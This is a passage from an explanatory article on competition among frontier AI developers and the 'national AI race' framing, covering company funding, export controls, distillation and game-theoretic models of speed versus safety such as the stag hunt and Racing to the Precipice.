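# Competition among frontier AI developers and the idea of a national AI race

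## Who is competing, and what it means to call it a race

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. As of December 2026, eight companies make up most of the field: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. A few others, such as the Chinese firm Zhipu, are close behind. These companies compete for customers, investors and chips. Governments, especially the American government, often describe much the same activity as a race between countries. Officials and executives use that description to argue for lighter regulation, faster construction of power plants and limits on what China may buy.

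### The competitors

The companies differ in where their money comes from and in whether they publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training. Developers that keep the weights private sell access to the model over the internet, often through an API, which lets other companies' software query it. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run. Strictly defined, open source also requires releasing the training data and code, as Lambert explained in *Open Language Models* (2026).

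Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (2026). The offering had raised about $93.5 billion by the time it closed, and a private placement added $26 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private. In October it was near a deal to raise up to $30 billion from investors in the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026), which cited sources who called the round a bridge to a public listing. OpenAI's main GPT models are closed, but in August 2025 it published the weights of a smaller family called gpt-oss.

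Google pays for its Gemini models out of its advertising and cloud businesses and publishes weights only for smaller models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has been part of SpaceX, the rocket company, since February 2026 and depends on it for money. It has published weights for older versions of its Grok model. Meta draws on advertising profits from Facebook and Instagram. In October it kept its strongest models, called Muse Wonder, closed, and a few days later it published the weights of a weaker one, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Under the license, companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta to deploy the model, according to Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026).

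The Chinese developers publish more of their models. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, raised $3.5 billion from private investors in July at a valuation of $35 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. That month it released the weights of its Kimi K3 model. Alibaba funds its Qwen models from its online shopping and cloud computing businesses. It publishes many of the models but keeps the largest closed. DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, has raised nearly $16 billion in a single funding round, partly from state-backed institutions, The Information reported in *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Company records list the internet firm Tencent, the battery maker CATL and two state-owned carriers, China Mobile and China Telecom, among the backers, according to Yicai Global's *China's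 DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

Moonshot's July valuation was about a fortieth of Anthropic's in November. The gap in capability is far smaller; Moonshot's newest model was 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, by the measure used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). American companies have more compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI models. The US government tries to preserve that advantage with export controls, which are legal limits on selling technology abroad, in this case chiefly advanced AI chips. A White House official has accused Moonshot of training its K3 model on restricted Nvidia chips.

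Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another way for trailing developers to catch up. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, cite Anthropic's report of more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which the company attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax.

### Two contests under one word

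Companies compete for customers and capital. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against OpenAI's $10 billion, and holds 55 percent of what businesses spend on language models through APIs, while OpenAI still leads among consumers. Which company is ahead therefore depends on the measure. Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic, both bought its shares in the private placement, as did Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry. A company that owns shares in a rival has some reason to want that rival to do well, so the comparison to a race is imperfect.

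Fear of being overtaken changes how competing AI developers and governments behave, and these changes are called race dynamics. The best-known worry is a race to the bottom, in which competitors lower their safety standards because each fears losing to a less careful rival. Some people in the industry hope instead for a race to the top, in which competitors raise their standards because staff, customers or the public reward them for it. Competition alone does not determine which will happen.

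States compete for military power, wealth and influence. The White House opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards. The national-competitiveness framing presents AI policy chiefly as a contest between countries. Governments that use this framing mostly depend on private companies to build the models, but they control the permits, power supply, export rules, liability rules and public money that affect this work.

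Companies and governments need each other, so each can use the other's reasons for competing. Companies cite the rivalry between countries when they want something from government. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay in August calling for faster building of energy capacity to keep up with rivals like China, and defending distillation. Zuckerberg argued that restricting the practice would keep the United States from leading, as Chan reported in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026). Meta had by then struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so freedom to learn from stronger models would have helped it whatever China did. Arbel and Tokson collect similar appeals from lobbyists who wanted a ten-year ban on state-level AI regulation. One lobbyist warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow the country down in its race with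 China.

Politicians reason the other way, from the national contest to the needs of companies. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in May 2025, argued that the United States would beat China by out-innovating it and should not burden developers with European-style rules. On this reasoning, a company's freedom to move quickly is a national asset, and a foreign company's product is a move by its country. When Moonshot released K3 in July, American technology shares fell, and commentators took it as a sign that China's laboratories could keep pace despite export controls.

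National and commercial interests do not always coincide. Whether Anthropic or OpenAI comes first matters a great deal to their shareholders but little to the Pentagon. If every Chinese laboratory closed, OpenAI would still have to compete with Anthropic and Google, so a rule that held back China would leave much of the commercial pressure in place. The two kinds of interest conflict directly over distillation. The Trump administration has promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distill American models, while Zuckerberg defends the practice on the grounds that it supports American leadership.

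### What a literal race has

A footrace has a known course, a finish line and one winner. The American government treats AI as roughly that type of contest, with "a single finish line and a single victor" in the words of RealClearWorld's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). An arms race is more loosely defined. According to CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, the phrase became prominent in the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its European competitors built warships against one another, and it returned with German rearmament in the 1930s and with nuclear weapons after the Second World War. Those contests had no finish line. Each side built because the other was building, and the race could go on for decades without a winner.

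The Action Plan compares AI development to the space race, saying that America won that race and must now win the AI race too. The law professors Arbel and Tokson answer that the space race ended with a flag on the Moon, but AI has no equivalent moment, and a country that leads one year can fall behind the next. The only lasting victory they can imagine would be for the leader to use its advantage to disable its competitor permanently, by conquest or the threat of annihilation. They think anyone who means this by "winning" should have to defend it openly.

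One serious candidate for a finish line, though, is a decisive strategic advantage, an idea introduced in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead large enough to let its holder dominate every rival. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, sketches two routes to it in a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might cripple an adversary's military command through cyberattacks. Or it might pull away from rivals through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their more capable successors. If that process took only weeks or hours once it passed some threshold, rivals might never catch whoever reached the threshold first, which would make it a finish line in the full sense.

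Wang doubts it, because Chinese laboratories are close enough to follow, and unless the advantage were decisive at once, the United States could no more keep a monopoly than it could keep one on the atomic bomb. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, who quotes the letter, argues that it mattered enormously that the United States had the bomb first in 1945, rather than Nazi Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union, but that it is less clear how much a country lost during the Cold War by getting it second, third or fourth. He therefore thinks the importance of being first in AI depends on whether AI will outclass nuclear weapons, and on whether America and China are in a struggle like the Second World War or a long contest for advantage like the Cold War.

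In a winner-take-all contest, the first to finish gets all or nearly all of the prize, but a contest can have a finish line and still reward those who finish later. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI knowledge leaks too quickly for AI to be winner-take-all. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and disclosed little about how it worked. DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later. Competitors could tell from the release of o1 alone that the approach was worth pursuing, so OpenAI's progress helped them advance too. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge exceptions: countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest computer chips,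 because those depend on factories, capital and know-how that nobody can download. AI depends on both published methods and compute, so it is hard to predict whether a lead in AI would last.

People argue less about the course of the race, though the comparison may be weakest there because what it takes to lead can change. Arbel and Tokson write that the American lead before o1 came largely from chips, data and capital, but that algorithms mattered more afterwards, and Chinese laboratories could innovate in those. People also disagree about where the course should lead. Wang would have the two countries compete to "win the AI future", which includes getting companies and workers to use the technology. Chatham House (2023) went further and proposed that if the aim were accountable and fair AI, a country's strengths would include the rule of law, a free press and broad education. It added that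 assuming a race leaves little room to discuss these strengths.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, doubts that the competitors know what the prize is. *AI as a Trojan horse race* compares them to rival cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or hostile agents. Grace argues that the number of people building AI fast does not show that doing so is in their interests, and likens them to champions playing furious chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The objection works only if AI may really be dangerous to the side that builds it, which depends on the technology rather than on the rivals.

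Two countries that mistakenly believe they are in a race can start one, even if the prize they are competing for does not exist. Each sees the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more, a pattern that scholars of international relations call the security dilemma.

### Three claims and the evidence they need

One claim in this debate is that competition makes developers take more risk, and spend more, than they otherwise would. This is hard to test because nobody can observe how Anthropic would behave if OpenAI did not exist. Researchers can use formal models to work out the conditions under which rivalry would make careful actors careless. They can also run experiments that remove the rival and observe what changes, but these involve small stakes and simplified choices. Company records show real decisions and the reasons executives gave for them, though executives may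 have chosen those reasons because they were convenient.

Financial data look firmer but need the same care. Before its listing, Anthropic described investments "that may seem irresponsibly large at first glance" (Collins, 2026, *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*). *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company also warned investors of safety risks, huge computing costs and fierce competition with OpenAI. But Anthropic attributed its growth to demand for Claude, and a monopolist with the same customers would also be building data centers. Showing that the race inflates spending would require separating the spending that meets customer demand from the spending that responds to rivals.

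The claim that one country can win the AI race depends on how large the leads are, how quickly copying erodes them, and how steeply recursive self-improvement compounds. Researchers can measure all of these at least in part. The further claim that a country must win depends on the consequences of coming second, for which the evidence is mostly historical analogy and argument. Speeches and policy documents show that powerful people believe both claims, which helps predict what they will do but does not show that the claims are true.

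The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, objects that some people are inconsistent. They call AI an ordinary technology when the subject is alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and then call it a race that leaves no time for alignment. If AI resembles electricity or the automobile, a country that comes second can copy the technology and catch up. If AI is so powerful that coming first is decisive, a badly aligned system is dangerous enough to justify taking time for alignment. Someone could still favor racing, accepting a risk of accident to avoid a greater risk of domination by a rival, but they would have to weigh the two risks.

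The remaining claim is that the wealth from winning should pay for public welfare, for instance through a public wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns pay for public spending or payments to residents. Measurement can't settle whether it should, but evidence can bear on whether there will be large profits, who will own them and whether a government can collect a share. OpenAI's operating loss in its latest quarter was 24 times Anthropic's, though accounting differences blur the comparison, and some of the investors backing OpenAI are in the Gulf. An American company could therefore come first and still send much of the gain abroad, and a country that came second could still tax whatever AI profits it had.

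## Models in which developers choose once between speed and safety

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In its simplest models of AI competition, each developer chooses once between speed and caution, without seeing what its rivals choose. These models leave out how rivals change pace over time and how much they spend in total, but they do much to explain why people who agree about the dangers of AI disagree about whether developers can avoid a race to the bottom.

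### Two games that differ by one number

In this model, two developers, A and B, each choose either to be careful, testing their systems thoroughly before moving on, or to cut corners to save time. The table gives the value of each outcome to A and then to B.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cuts corners | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B is careful, developer A gets a payoff of 3 by being careful too and 5 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by cutting corners. A therefore does better by cutting corners whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both cut corners and get 1, when they could each have had 3 by being careful. Even if A were certain that B would be careful, A would still gain by cutting corners, so a promise to be careful doesn't change the outcome unless someone can enforce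 it.

The reward for cutting corners against a careful rival might be smaller, say 2 instead of 5, because a rushed system is dangerous to its own maker. The other numbers stay the same.

| Stag hunt | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A cuts corners | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. If both developers are careful, each gets a payoff of 3 and would get less by cutting corners. Mutual caution is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Mutual corner-cutting is also an equilibrium, since a developer that is careful while the other cuts corners gets nothing. Which equilibrium occurs depends on how much each developer trusts the other to be careful. With these payoffs,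 developer A should be careful if it thinks developer B is at least 50 percent likely to be careful.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that competition between the United States and China is closer to a stag hunt than to a race. In a race, they write, the players want something that only one of them can enjoy and that neither can keep the other from reaching. AI models are the reverse. OpenAI can shut out Chinese users, and one country's use of a model does not prevent another's, as with DeepSeek's models, which anyone can run. The "stag" is partly avoiding disastrous mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other, and partly the gains from developing AI commercially.

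Babic and Wong are right only if a country does worse by racing against a cooperative rival than by cooperating, and that does not follow from the type of good AI is. Two countries can run copies of the same model and still care a great deal who had it six months earlier, if six months is long enough to gain a military advantage. Their argument holds only if a lead is worth little or pursuing it endangers the leader. Each government must also believe that the other will keep their agreement, which fits Babic and Wong's call for international institutions that can settle disputes.

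*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a formula for how dangerous building AI must be before a side does better to pause when its rival pauses. Let W be the value of winning with an AI that the winner controls, D the (negative) value of losing control of it, and q the chance of losing control. If the rival pauses, building is worth (1 − q)W + qD and pausing is worth zero, so building is the worse choice when q is above W/(W + |D|). The formula does not include the harm from losing to the other side. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. If it is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it.

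That harm does affect how much a government must trust its rival before pausing. If the ratio is still nine to one and losing the race is as bad as winning is good, a government that puts the chance of losing control at 20 percent should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to pause. If it put the chance of losing control at 11 percent, just over the threshold, it would have to be 90 percent sure that its rival would pause. With the chance at 20 percent but losing the race three times as bad as winning is good, the required 44 percent would rise to 62 percent. Someone who dreads Chinese dominance can therefore accept that the game is a stag hunt and still refuse to pause. One reader of the essay added that leaders who expect AI to defeat aging may value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold again.

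Other writers still use the prisoner's dilemma as a model. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a version in which two countries would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means systems that can do a wide range of mental work at or above the human level. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing is not in a country's own interest, because it makes an opponent more likely to race. A game in which both sides choose once, at the same moment, cannot represent that effect.

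### Racing to the precipice

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and picks any safety level s from 0 to 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

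A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more relative to haste when the maximum skill level, µ, is large, because the gaps between teams are then usually too wide for a team to close by skimping on safety.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth se, which is the chance s that the AI works multiplied by the value e of being the team that built it. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The team stops lowering its safety when the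 gain, εse/µ, equals the loss, ε/n. It therefore chooses s = µ/(en), or full safety if µ is at least en.

With two teams, complete enmity and µ = 1, both teams choose a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Each team wins half the time and half of its wins avoid disaster, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If one team cut its safety to 0.4, it would win 59.5 percent of the time, but its expected payoff would fall to 0.238. If it raised its safety to 0.6, it would win 40.5 percent of the time, and its expected payoff would be 0.243. The result resembles the prisoner's dilemma, but with a range of safety levels instead of two choices. Neither team gains by changing its level alone, although each would have an expected payoff of 0.5 if both chose full safety.

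Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams gamble and strong ones can afford to be careful. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader needs just enough haste to discourage the runner-up, and sets its safety at its lead divided by e, so the closest races are the riskiest. With µ = 1, the equations give these chances of disaster:

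| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them in every column, but this does not hold for all values of µ. When µ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 4.0 percent with five teams and 4.7 percent with two. The risk is lower with five because only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team seldom comes first among five.

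In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI researchers were close to knowing nothing, because nobody could tell how hard AI would be or which route would lead there. Frontier developers now publish test scores and sell models that their rivals can examine, and the leads between them are short. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, these conditions are dangerous. They mostly suggested reducing enmity and the number of teams, for example by sharing technology and merging into joint projects.

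### Why firms race when winning is a bad bet

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, replace the teams with firms that have limited resources. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, the model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and that AGI might end in catastrophe. A catastrophe would hurt every firm, whichever one caused it.

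A single firm has no rivals, so it gains from speed only by getting the prize sooner. If the same resources are divided among several firms, speed also raises each firm's chance of winning at the others' expense. *Racing to the Precipice* adds that a developer benefits from its own caution only if it wins, which each new rival makes less likely. Each firm therefore moves resources from safety to speed. AGI arrives earlier, and the risk of doom once it arrives goes up, even though the industry has no more resources than before.

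Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In smaller markets, a firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain.

An invented example shows how a firm can rationally race to build AGI even if it would prefer that nobody built it. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, doom is worth −100 to every firm, and the chance of doom is 60 percent. Winning is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100, or −20. Losing to an equally careless rival is worth −60, because the loser faces the same risk with no chance at the prize. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, which is worth 0. But a firm that drops out does not stop the others, so it stays in. In Dziuda's words, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

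*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about when rivals deploy. Because a shared catastrophe enters every rival's calculation equally, it cancels out and deters nobody, however large it is. In the invented example, this holds only if one firm's restraint leaves the danger unchanged. If a firm's exit let the others slow down enough to bring the chance of catastrophe below 20 percent, leaving would be worth more than −20, and the firm should leave.

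In the 2026 model, if a firm can convince its rivals that it will move more slowly and spend more on safety, they have reason to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. A common rule that limits speed or risk for every competitor at once removes the need for any firm to go first. Bueno de Mesquita points out that executives who ask for such rules may therefore be acting in their own interest, since a rule would relieve them of the pressure to keep pace.

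Mergers lower the risk of doom by reducing the number of firms. Giving each firm more resources, such as compute, always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Below the critical market size, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms put some of them into safety. A cap on chips could therefore increase the risk in a small market, though it would reduce the risk in a market above the critical size. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A government project that put safety ahead of speed could also help, partly by making private firms more cautious. The critical size depends on how large the prize and the harm are, which nobody has measured, so it is unclear whether the current market, with eight main frontier developers, is above or below it.

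Adding competitors does not raise the risk in every kind of race. In an earlier paper by one of the three, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. Going from one player to two creates the danger, but further players make everyone less reckless. The 2026 paper has a different result because it models a different kind of harm, in which the danger depends on how firms divide a limited budget.

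### What compute costs and who can cause the disaster

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, look more closely at resources by having developers buy compute at a price. Each developer decides how much to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety:

p = B·Xₚ^β and s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

Here p is performance, s is the odds of avoiding a disaster (s = 3 means three to one, or 75 percent), and Xₚ and Xₛ are the compute used for performance and safety. A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ describes how much harder a more capable system is to make safe.

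If a developer doubles both amounts of compute, s, the odds of avoiding disaster, changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5, the odds fall by 16 percent if θ is 1.5 and rise by 19 percent if θ is 0.5. So when identical developers all pay the same price for compute, raising that price makes AI safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Anyone who wants to slow AI down by raising the price of chips is assuming, perhaps unknowingly, that capability grows faster than safety as compute increases. Jensen and colleagues note that researchers know much less about how safety scales than about how performance does.

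Export controls raise the price of compute for some developers but not others, which has different effects from raising it for everyone. A large enough subsidy to one developer brings the chance of disaster arbitrarily close to zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the favored developer can use its cheap compute for safety. A modest subsidy, however, can increase the danger. The result for large subsidies assumes that the developer wants performance only to beat its rivals. A company that also wants stronger models for other reasons, such as customers paying for them, might not turn to safety once it had no competition.

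Jensen and colleagues find that supporting whichever developer cares most about safety is often the wrong choice. If caring means believing that safety is hard to achieve, supporting that developer is better when its rivals think safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. This rule no longer holds when any developer can cause one. If caring instead means dreading a disaster more, it is often better to subsidize the less careful rival. With a comfortable lead, that rival can put some effort into safety, while the careful developer will not give up much safety to catch up. Jensen and colleagues computed these results for many combinations of parameter values and did not prove them in general.

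In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster. This assumption fits a superintelligence that decides everything once it exists. It fits cyberattacks and biological weapons less well, because the fifth-best AI system might be good enough to help with either. If losers can cause disasters too, a policy that helps one careful company get ahead protects the public less if it makes the others more reckless.

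### Harm that a company can stop

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study a less final kind of harm. Two firms each have a system that is unsafe with probability λ. Each firm can release its system at once, or spend a period on beta testing, which may reveal a fault, and then decide whether to release it. A safe system earns a profit of 1 per period if its maker has the market to itself. An unsafe system causes an accident that costs society D. The firm pays L of that in liability and then withdraws the system. If one firm releases a safe system early and the other follows later, the early firm keeps a market share k of more than half.

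Suppose that testing finds every fault, that later profits count as much as present ones, and that the two systems are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. Let λ be 52 percent and L be 1. An immediate release loses 0.04 on average (0.48 − 0.52), and the firms learn nothing from it that a test would not show, so together they would do best to wait. But a head start is worth (1 − λ)(k − ½) to the firm that gets it. If k is 0.7, this is 0.096, and each firm releases at once whatever the other does.

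If k is 0.55, the head start is worth only 0.024, and a firm should wait if its rival waits. If the rival releases, the two firms share the market and therefore the loss. Each firm's share of the loss is then 0.02, so releasing becomes worthwhile. Choi and colleagues attribute this case to the fear of missing out. It has the structure of a stag hunt, since the firms may either wait together or rush together, and both are better off waiting.

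When tests are weaker, firms may also wait too long. Suppose λ is 60 percent, tests catch 75 percent of unsafe systems, and k is 0.6. If either firm released at once, the two would earn a total of 0.2, compared with about 0.14 if both waited. But a firm that released alone would get 0.04, less than the 0.07 it would get if both waited, while the firm that watched would get 0.16. Both firms therefore wait, since each would rather the other release first.

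This delay costs the firms money, but it may benefit everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that when accidents would do great harm to society, both firms should hold back in the first period, unless later benefits count for much more than present ones. Their result also requires that a firm can end the harm by withdrawing its product. A firm can learn from its rival's accident only if it survives the accident, so the incentive to wait disappears if the accident would cause extinction.

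The gap between the full harm, D, and the developer's liability, L, is a hazard externality, the risk to others that the developer does not count. With a single firm, a court or legislature could correct for it by setting L at D/(1 + C), where C is the benefit that consumers get beyond the firm's profit. This is less than the full harm because the firm does not collect the full benefit. With two firms, the correct liability is not enough, because each still has an incentive to release early to get a head start. Choi and colleagues conclude that direct regulation based on risk, such as the EU's AI Act, may be justified. Liability is even weaker against a catastrophe, since a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

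### Safety that customers can see

Companies may also gain business by being safe. Jensen and colleagues allow for this with a low or negative θ, and give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency loses reputation. An agency that pays to make the chatbot safer has fewer accidents and so lower costs, which lets it take sales from the others.

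Each agency therefore invests more in safety than would maximize the profits of the whole industry. As in *Racing to the Precipice*, agencies try to gain at a rival's expense, but here they do so by investing in safety. By Tsoy's equations, when five agencies sell services that are moderately good substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), each gains 2.3 times as much from cutting its own costs as the industry gains from the same cut. But stronger competition also reduces profits, and adding agencies to a small market can lower the total investment in safety.

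These agencies are the customers of a company like Anthropic or OpenAI. The provider in Tsoy's model may invest too little in safety, because it bargains with each agency over fees and receives only part of the value that its safety work creates. In the model, a legal minimum standard never lowers this investment, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. The main model has only one provider, so it offers little insight into how frontier developers respond to one another.

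Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. A travel agency soon finds out when its chatbot has misled someone, but it cannot tell that one model has a 2 percent chance of contributing to a catastrophe and another a 1 percent chance. Even if it could, it would have little reason to pay more for the safer model, because most of the protection would go to other people. Competition could therefore lead a developer to fix the failures its customers complain about while spending less on preventing a catastrophe.

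## Models of how fast rivals go and when they would slow down

Newer models include the timing of developers' choices, the chance to respond to a rival, or both. They differ on whether self-interest alone could slow the race, mostly because they differ in their assumptions about what developers can see and do.

### The race in months

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can do machine learning engineering on its own and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer picks one research share for the whole period. This share is the fraction of its compute it uses to make models more capable. Another 5 percent of its compute goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Each developer's compute doubles every six months, regardless of the share it picks.

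Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, and grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) · √(xK)

where x is the research share, K is the developer's compute and φ(F) is the productivity of research at each level of capability. φ rises tenfold over the period because better models help more with research, so progress speeds up. With half its compute in research, a developer takes 18 months, and about 15 of them go on the first half of the scale.

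The square root means that a developer needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. Solving the equation gives the arrival time T, in months, for any research share:

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) · (2^(18/12) − 1)

If x is 0.5, the right side is 2.83 and T is 18 months. If x is 0.25, the right side is 3.59 and T is 22.1 months, so halving the research share delays arrival by only about four months. If compute did not grow, the same cut would stretch 18 months to 25.5. The delay is shorter when compute grows because a slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage. Even a developer with a research share of 0.06 percent would arrive in 69 months, because its compute would have grown nearly 3,000-fold by then.

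Delay is useful because safety research continues in the meantime. The hazard, meaning the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet, is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, k is the danger of each step up to a model whose properties nobody knows yet, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by 64 percent. A slower developer reaches each level with more safety knowledge but spends more months exposed to h. If safety research added nothing to S, delay would only add exposure, and even a common rule would not slow developers down.

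Gan took the 18 months, the three companies and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group offered the figures "for the sake of example," so Gan's results describe one scenario and do not estimate how dangerous the real race is.

### Three reasons to hurry

A catastrophe would wipe out all three developers' stakes, whoever caused it. Otherwise, one developer wins a prize worth as much as the three stakes combined, and arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning. A developer a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

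Gan calls the hazard that a developer removes by waiting one more month the value of a month. A developer keeps slowing down as long as that value is above a hurdle:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The hurdle has three parts.

| Part of the incentive | Formula | Baseline, percent a month |
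|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.50 |

Discounting is the ordinary preference for getting money sooner. The hazard externality is the risk that a developer's speed adds for its two rivals. A developer that counts only a third of the loss will wait a month only if doing so reduces the hazard three times as much, by 0.75 instead of 0.25. The contest adds the most. One developer gets the prize however fast the three go, so a developer can improve its odds only by lowering the others'.

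A common rule that set the same research share for all three would remove the last two parts. The industry would then slow down until a month was worth only 0.25 percent. Gan also calculated what happens if only one part disappears:

| | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each developer counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
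| Racing, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the hazard externality closes 39 percent, and the average of the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because their effects multiply. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the harm gives the prize three times the weight it would otherwise have. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the three figures fall to 69, 20 and 44 percent, and the externality explains more of the gap on average than the contest does.

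The common rule in the table would nearly halt research and delay arrival by more than four years, which few governments would accept. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best share of compute for research would be 7.7 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent. Cutting the prize from half of what is at stake to a quarter would achieve about as much. Racing developers would then put 8.4 percent of their compute into research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent.

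### Restraint, publication and audits

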